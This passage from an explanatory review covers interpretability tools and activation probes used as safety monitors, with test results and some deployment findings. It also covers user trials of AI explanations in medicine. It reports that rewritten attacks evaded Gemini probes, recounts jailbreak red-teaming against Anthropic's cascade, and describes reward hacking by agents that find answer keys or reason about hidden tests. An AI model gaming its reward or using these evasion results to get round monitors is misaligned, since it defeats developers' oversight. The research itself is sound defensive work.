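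The other limitation is the computation required. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token in a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens. For much longer conversations, auditors have to choose which parts to describe.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

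An auditor looking for an unknown motive needs a tool that can suggest ideas, but a company that wants to detect harmful requests already knows what to look for and can collect labelled examples. For the company, an ordinary probe is the obvious alternative.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith et al., 2025) compared probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Probes trained directly on the model's activations did better than probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's features, and took far fewer resources to make. The team at Google DeepMind then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

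Tillman and Mossing (2025), two OpenAI researchers, reached a more favourable result in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They tested both kinds of probe on a version of GPT-4o, with tasks such as spotting harassment, violence and wrong answers. The sparse autoencoder gave better probes when no computing power was available for extra processing of each message. They summarise earlier research that suggests a likely reason for the disagreement. The negative studies had found little or no benefit unless the probe used each item's highest value anywhere in the passage. For example, a threat in the second sentence of a long message may strongly activate an item there but leave only a faint trace by the last word.

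When extra processing was allowed, a different method worked best. Tillman and Mossing asked the model whether the passage contained, for example, violence, and applied an ordinary probe to the activations that the question produced. This method needs no dictionary, whereas the dictionary in their other method had about half a million items and required 136 billion tokens of initial training.

The main remaining advantage of sparse autoencoders was that they might reveal problems nobody thought to label. These comparisons don't settle whether they can, and the audits test it more directly. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit in AuditBench and no reliable benefit in the May 2026 audit, so the case for them as a safety tool is currently weak.

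### Reading single neurons

A network's own units, its neurons, now look easier to interpret than researchers assumed when they turned to sparse autoencoders. Neurons had seemed unreadable because a single one may become active on unrelated inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons represent a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, so an explanation in terms of neurons needn't have many more parts than one that uses sparse autoencoders.

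Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that earlier researchers paid too much attention to what makes a neuron active and too little to what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

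The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), tested practical uses for neurons. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The auditor compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, which an outside auditor with only the finished model couldn't do.

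The most practical result concerned unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that had undergone unlearning for cyberattack knowledge. The models' scores on a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions had dropped towards chance, while their general performance held up. The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of the 23 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

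In models treated with the methods that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text. These neurons added noise that spoiled the answer but left the knowledge in place. With some other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it in layers near the end. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

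Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning add substantial new information to the model, so an answer that seems to have survived may have come from the test. That objection doesn't apply to the 14 models, because measuring the probability of an answer doesn't change the model. It is a stronger objection to the restoration experiment, which puts back values from before the unlearning. The study also didn't test whether any of the 23 models could help someone carry out an attack. Still, the study is good evidence that a low score on the standard test doesn't mean the knowledge is gone.

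### Faults that nobody planted

Nobody planted the failure of those unlearning methods, but the researchers knew what knowledge to look for. Investigators have no such hint for most faults in deployed models. Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find, because further training on a narrow set of examples tends to leave a concept active even when nothing in the prompt relates to it. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can often find the word by listing the concepts active at the start of a reply and removing those that the prompt explains.

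Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for faults that no one had introduced on purpose. An agent read thousands of model responses, picked out surprising ones, and edited the prompts to find what had caused them. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could produce. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but its results could be higher than "max". The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

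The researchers turned these experiments into questions with known answers. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions on either model tested. They also did not help when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the agent used them.

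The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Learning that Gemma's activations represent "max", "min" and a range of numbers adds little for someone who can already see them in the conversation.

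This doesn't contradict the May 2026 audit, where the vital clue, a belief about reward models, was not in the prompts. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the cause was always in the prompt, which the agent could read. The tests also leave out methods that alter a model's activations, and nobody knows how well even a perfect tool could have done. The practical lesson is to edit the prompt and run the model again when the cause of a strange reply may be in the prompt. A full investigation of that kind cost about one or two dollars.

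Such edits help less when the suspected cause is an aim that the model learned in training, or an unspoken belief that it is being tested. The main evidence in these cases comes from planted faults, and the results depend heavily on how researchers plant them. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that picked up a fault during ordinary training. Such a fault might be harder to find because it is more spread out, or easier because nobody trained the model to hide it.

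Real faults that developers have since traced to particular training data would make a better test, because the cause is known and nobody designed it. The test would still need to include an investigator working without the tool, for comparison. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In all four, Claude Opus could guess that cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

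## Monitors that read a model's internal activity in live products

A live product has to check every request within moments, which leaves no time for an audit or for translating each activation into hundreds of words. Developers instead use a much simpler interpretability tool, the probe. Google runs probes in Gemini, and Anthropic has tested them on Claude's real traffic.

### How a probe turns activations into an alarm

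A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through dozens of layers. At every layer, each token has its own activation, a list of several thousand numbers. A basic probe takes the activations from one layer, often near the middle. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives every token a score:

$$s_j = w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation for token $j$ and $w$ is the list of weights. The probe then pools the token scores into a single score for the whole text. The simplest way is to average them:

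$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j + b\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The product raises an alarm if $p$ is above a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose activations had only three numbers and the weights were 2, −1 and 0.5. A token with the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1) would score 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. If the other three tokens of a short message scored 1, −1 and 1, the average would be 1. With $b$ at −0.5, $p$ would be about 0.62, which is below a threshold of 0.9, so the monitor would let the message through.

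Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model, using texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The developer then uses a separate set of examples to choose $\tau$, which determines how many attacks the probe misses and how many harmless users it disturbs.

The probe adds little computation because the language model has to compute the activations anyway to answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe using all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The developer still needs labelled examples, and has to train a new probe whenever the underlying model changes.

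### Long prompts and the Gemini study

The fullest account of building such a monitor is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to filter because a defender asking how a past break-in worked uses much the same vocabulary as an attacker.

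The probes learned from about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged its token scores missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text outweighed the attack in the average. If a harmful request has 30 tokens that score 5 each, and the harmless text around it scores −1 per token, the average in a 60-token prompt is 2. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.9998, which is too close to the −1 of an entirely harmless prompt for a threshold to be useful.

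Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem, since the maximum is 5 in both prompts. But then any single token can set off a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of setting off a false alarm.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average of the token scores in each window, and keeps the highest average. It learns the weights during training. A harmful sentence fills several windows wherever it appears, while averaging lowers a high score on a single stray token.

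| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Automated attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe, maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Probe, highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Probe, weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
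| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Using the maximum was unreliable, and one variant that did so flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the best. This typically lowered the overall error by about 0.3 percentage points, while the main designs' typical errors differed by up to about 4 points, so the choice of pooling rule mattered more than the random start. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, to try about 2,500 designs, and it arrived at taking the maximum on its own.

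### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

How much a 1% false positive rate matters in a product depends on how many of the requests are harmful. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its probe has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
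| Flagged by the probe | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

If the service refused everything the probe flagged, more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. But the probe works very well as a filter for a second check. It flags 10,940 requests, or 1.1% of the traffic, which is few enough for a large model to examine each one. If that model catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's, about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged, so nine in ten refusals would be right. Recall would fall to about 90%, because the large model would miss 5% of the harmful requests it examined, in addition to the 50 that the probe let through.

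Independence is the generous assumption here. A harmless question full of alarming words may well fool both stages.

The 95% figure is also optimistic when requests differ from the training data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite an earlier study in which a probe caught 43% of the target cases at a 1% false positive rate under distribution shift, while the best language model monitor caught about 55%. At 43%, the probe in the example would catch 430 harmful requests and miss 570. The second stage would then have slightly less to read, which operators could mistake for an improvement.

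### Sending only the doubtful cases to a larger model

The cascade in the Gemini study has two thresholds. If the probe's score for a request is below the lower one, the request passes. If the score is above the upper one, the system treats the request as an attack. A language model classifies only the requests that score in between.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Flash alone had a lower overall error than the probe alone (2.04% against 2.64%, on a scale that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily), but the two make different mistakes. When the probe's score is extreme, it is right more often than Flash, so sending those requests to Flash would add errors and expense.

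The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and because Kramár and colleagues made the comparison by sweeping the thresholds over the test data. They also give two figures for the share of requests that the lowest-error setting sends to Flash, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Both are too high for a cost of one fiftieth if requests are of similar length, so that cost must belong to a setting that sends fewer requests to Flash. The saving itself isn't in doubt, because a probe costs so little that nearly the whole cost depends on the share of requests sent to Flash.

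Attackers who adapt remain a largely unsolved problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests to evade detection, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them. An attack counted only if it drew an answer that an automated judge considered truly harmful. The test used one attempt per request, while a determined attacker would make more. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't much reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results on other detectors give little reason to expect otherwise.

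These findings shaped the probes that Google then put into user-facing versions of Gemini. But the error rates come from test sets, which can't show how often the deployed probes fire or how many of those detections are correct.

### Anthropic's cascade on a month of real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues tested their cascade on live requests. Their probe screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike Google's, it uses activations from every layer instead of one, and it keeps scoring while the model writes its answer, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

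A probe that scores unfinished answers is harder to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. For example, two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about solvents before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening, since it leads to harm half the time. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the training loss towards the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without penalty.

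On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the resulting probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, only slightly more than a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the job, but it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the trained model made fairly different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked clearly better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens everything, the trained model examines whatever the probe flags, and the verdict combines both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe.

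Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or 500 in every million requests. The first Constitutional Classifiers had added more than seven times as many refusals. Some of the flagged requests would have been real attempts at misuse, so the rate of mistaken refusals is below 0.05%, but measuring it would require checking those requests. The new system needs about an eighth of the computation of a similar cascade without probes.

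The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts against the system with probes, red teamers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Red teaming of the cascade without probes found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 on average, and would find one or none almost half the time, so the two systems may be equally strong. Experts outside the paid programme eventually found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes.

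Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also screens in two tiers, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation touches on a high-risk subject such as biology.

### Goodfire's detectors for personal data and cheating

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, so that Rakuten can remove them before further processing. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has Anthropic as an investor, which is worth remembering when reading its results.

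This detector runs each message through a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of using the activations of the model that answers the customer. A sparse autoencoder encodes the small model's activations, and the probe works on the result. Because Rakuten has to run this extra model, the detector doesn't have the near-zero cost of the Gemini probe. Goodfire reports that it costs 10 to 500 times less than asking a large language model to find the personal data, with similar accuracy.

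To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the detector entirely on invented messages. On real messages, which varied more in format and length, the version with the sparse autoencoder performed much better than probes on the raw activations. Most laboratory comparisons had favoured the raw activations. Goodfire suggests that the shift from invented to real data may have been larger than the shifts in those studies, and that the mixture of Japanese and English may also have contributed.

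Goodfire's probe on Llama 3.1 8B found personal data with an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the model itself was prompted to find it. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Prompting a small model is a weak baseline, however. DeBERTa, an even smaller model that Goodfire trained directly on the task, found as many exact matches as the probe and more items when partial matches counted. Goodfire concedes that such a model is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a company already running Llama can add probes for other things with almost no extra computation and without affecting the existing ones.

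The second detector is for reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by finding the answer key to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on which of three open models and three benchmarks was used. These percentages depend heavily on the definition, since Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests, which many readers would not equate with stealing the answers.

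To build the monitor, Goodfire took the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of simple, invented code examples. It then checked which internet passages most strongly matched the resulting direction, and one was about computer makers who tune machines to do well on speed tests. Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and proposes using them to pause training runs and to find broken tasks that reward cheating.

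The check with internet passages supports the claim that the direction is related to cheating, but it doesn't show the title's claim that the model "knows" it is cheating. In the passage about speed tests, someone describes gaming a metric without doing it. A monitor that responds to the topic of cheating could also flag an agent honestly discussing a flaw in its test.

### Harmful meaning or alarming words

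Probes for harmful requests may also rely on a shortcut, such as the wording of the request, much as the pneumonia classifier relied on the scanner mark. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from other collections.

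Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept the rest of the sentence, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When a language model rephrased a sample of them in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. A program that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original collections. The training collections evidently differed in style as well as in harmfulness, and the probes had learned the style.

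These probes read the last layer's activations at the last token, and their training data came from a couple of narrow collections. The Gemini team included harmless security questions in its training data, and its selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of such questions in testing. That rate is better evidence of how a carefully built probe performs, but it is still far too high for a system that refuses requests based on the probe alone.

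Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, made the test harder by also matching the subject. The main set has 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same subject, such as spreading a piece of malware and analysing it after an attack. Probes for five models were trained on 100 harmful and 100 unrelated harmless prompts, with thresholds set to catch about 95% of harmful ones. On the matched pairs, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests at the same thresholds, but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

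Within a pair, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of cases. A threshold can still be useless when the order within each pair is right. For example, if the harmful and legitimate requests about malware score 8 and 7, and those about lock-picking score 5 and 4, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful lock-picking request also blocks the legitimate malware request. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports a similar partial signal. Its probe scored a vulnerable piece of code above the corrected version 61% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

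Schwarz found that training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models tested, so the activations contain the information, but the first training set hadn't required the probe to use it. No training will let a probe resolve every case, because the text of a request doesn't prove whether the sender is authorised to do what it describes.

A cascade reduces false positives because its second stage can clear legitimate requests that the probe has flagged. This works for a general chatbot, where few people ask about malware. At a security company whose staff ask mostly about malware, a probe that flags most legitimate requests would send nearly everything to the second stage and save almost no compute.

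The second stage must be able to do what the probe can't, and not every guard model can. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors that check whether text complies with a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. When the researchers deleted the rule or swapped it for another, accuracy stayed the same for every probe and guard model tested. One guard cited the right clause more than 90% of the time but hardly ever changed its verdict when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. On unfamiliar data, a program that only counts words performed exactly as well on average as the researchers' own probe. Models that reasoned step by step did respond to the rule, so they are the natural second stage for this kind of work.

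David and Fomin, of the company Zenity, improved the probe itself by building on Tillman and Mossing's method of questioning the model before applying the probe. Across three open models, adding a short instruction to classify the user's message raised scores on kinds of attack absent from the training data by up to about four points out of 100. Asking the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, helped about as much on average as naming malicious and benign inputs. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that the probe has found harmfulness, and David and Fomin don't claim that it has.

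### Whether the original activations matter

One hope for probes is that a model's activations contain evidence that its words don't. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a monitor gains from the activations that produced an answer. The monitors had to judge whether a hint from the user, or an instruction hidden in a tool's output, had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used the original activations, while others used activations from the same model processing an altered record of the conversation, such as one with everything pasted into a single message.

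The score is AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across four models, it was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations and 0.95 to 0.97 with the pasted record. The original activations raised the score by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. They helped more in cases where rephrasing the request would have changed the model's behaviour, which are perhaps the cases a developer would most like to catch.

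These monitors were small trainable additions to the model and more powerful than ordinary probes, so the exact figures may not apply to probes. Still, the result suggests that the strongest argument for using probes in products is that they take little compute to run. Rakuten's detector is consistent with this, since it works well on the activations of a model that had no part in writing the reply.

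### Confidence as a rival signal

An even simpler way to detect false answers is to use the probability a language model assigns to each token it writes, since low probabilities often accompany mistakes. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure of confidence with probes on 500 trivia questions. Confidence did better in five of the seven models, and probes did slightly better in the two smallest. The gap was widest for Pythia-6.9B, where confidence had an AUROC of 0.76 and the probe had 0.66.

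All seven models are small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters. But *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, predicting when a language model will rely on a shortcut in physics questions. Its probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a measure of the model's uncertainty, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 135 groups of questions. With thresholds that allowed 10% false alarms, the uncertainty measure missed fewer cases than the probe.

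Probes can still be useful because confidence has two limitations. First, confidence is available only once the model has started to answer, whereas a probe can raise a warning beforehand. These early warnings were weak in the study by Roy and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66 in the two models where the early signal was clearest. Second, confidence does not help against misuse, because a model can be entirely confident while it explains something dangerous.

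A probe that predicts a model's mistakes may mostly be recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates predicting mistakes from recognising difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. Activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions across different questions once question difficulty was known, but they could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A product that drafts several answers could use such a probe to choose among them, even if the probe would be a poor guide to which questions to hand to a person.

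## Trials with users and surveys of practitioners

Developers of medical software often show an explanation along with a model's answer, hoping that doctors who see the basis for the answer will notice when it is wrong. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they reject it with and without an explanation.

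### Clinicians advised by a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) describe their trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They gave participants short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

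Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with a model's ratings. A standard model rated three of those six cases, and models that the researchers had trained to be biased rated the other three, for example by rating pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see a heat map of the X-ray with each rating, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

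Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the advice | Ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased advice by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a real benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave more than a third of the harm.

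The heat maps did reveal the problem to anyone who could interpret them. For patients over 80, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A participant had to recognise low bone density as a sign of age and then infer that the model was using age as a shortcut. That takes more thought than noticing a scanner mark in the corner, and each participant saw only three biased cases and so had little chance to learn the pattern.

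### How an explanation can raise accuracy by persuasion alone

Suppose an AI adviser is right in a share $a$ of cases. Let $r$ be people's accuracy when the advice is right, and $w$ their accuracy when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

An explanation that helps people catch errors raises $w$. One that only makes the advice more convincing raises $r$ but lowers $w$, because people also accept more wrong advice (overreliance). If the AI is usually right, $A$ goes up in both cases.

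Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in earlier studies that favoured explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained itself, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their score.

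Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant change. Explanations written by one of the researchers did no better, so the poor quality of automatic explanations can't be the whole reason explanations didn't help.

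The average combined two opposite effects. The explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books unaided, and the participants saw the correct answer after each review, so they may have learned to distrust the AI.

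Making the model itself simple doesn't necessarily help either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants, some of whom could see how the model calculated its predictions. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when they should. Seeing the calculation also made participants worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in.

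### Trials of written explanations

Those experiments mostly used highlighted words, heat maps or simple formulas. Language models can now write a fluent argument for any diagnosis, including a wrong one. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested such arguments on 623 members of the public in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026). Each person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Its advice raised people's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, and the table breaks down the change in percentage points.

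| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same, with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same, with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

With each step down the table, right advice helps more and wrong advice hurts more. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy, the explanation therefore helps overall only when $4.8a > 6.5(1-a)$, so the AI must be right more than about 58% of the time. In the trial it was right 83% of the time. Explanations of this kind are most harmful when the AI becomes less accurate, which is when a safety measure should help. If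 a distribution shift cut the AI's accuracy to 50% and people went on trusting it as before, the bare prediction would lower their accuracy by 3 points and the written explanation by nearly 4.

The trial also asked 153 primary care physicians to name a skin disease from a photograph. Without the AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and its help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since a physician can check an explanation against a diagnosis already in mind, while a lay person may use it to form an opinion. But the physicians' accuracy was already so low that wrong advice could not have reduced it much. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise matters, because the students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

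Written explanations helped the physicians' accuracy less than the other kinds of advice did, though the difference between written explanations and the bare prediction could be due to chance. But written explanations made the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which matters if doubtful cases go to a specialist.

Results from radiologists look more favourable. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some had no AI, while others received a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those with no AI and 7.2 points more than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues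 conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The study's data only weakly support that conclusion. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 80%, so part of the gain probably came from better advice. The reasoning still showed a benefit after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant effect on cases where all the versions of the advice were equally right or equally wrong.

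When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard output. They also accepted 94.0% of right diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, slightly more than the 90.8% they accepted with sound reasoning. Some of them would have known those diagnoses anyway, but there is no sign in these results that they used the reasoning to check the answer. The list of five diagnoses was the most misleading format, with radiologists following its top suggestion 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

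The design of an explanation may matter for accuracy too. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explained AI predictions than with predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to their experience. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and delegated more often and more effectively. This benefit doesn't require anyone to catch the AI in a particular mistake.

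*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), an experiment, measured separately how often people followed correct advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Accuracy improved, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

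Reviews that combine many experiments differ on how much explanations help on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) finds that explanations add little benefit over AI advice alone, and that studies with a higher risk of bias report larger gains. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis, finds that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation, but the studies with explanations may also have used different tasks or better AI systems. On average, people working with AI in these studies did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from 106 experiments.

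Changing the order of work may be easier than changing the explanation. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In their trial, showing written explanations first raised by 19 percentage points the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right, although each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Spitzer and colleagues cite other research in which early suggestions helped diagnosis and late ones hardly did, so committing to a diagnosis first may not suit every clinic.

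### A trial of a whole screening programme

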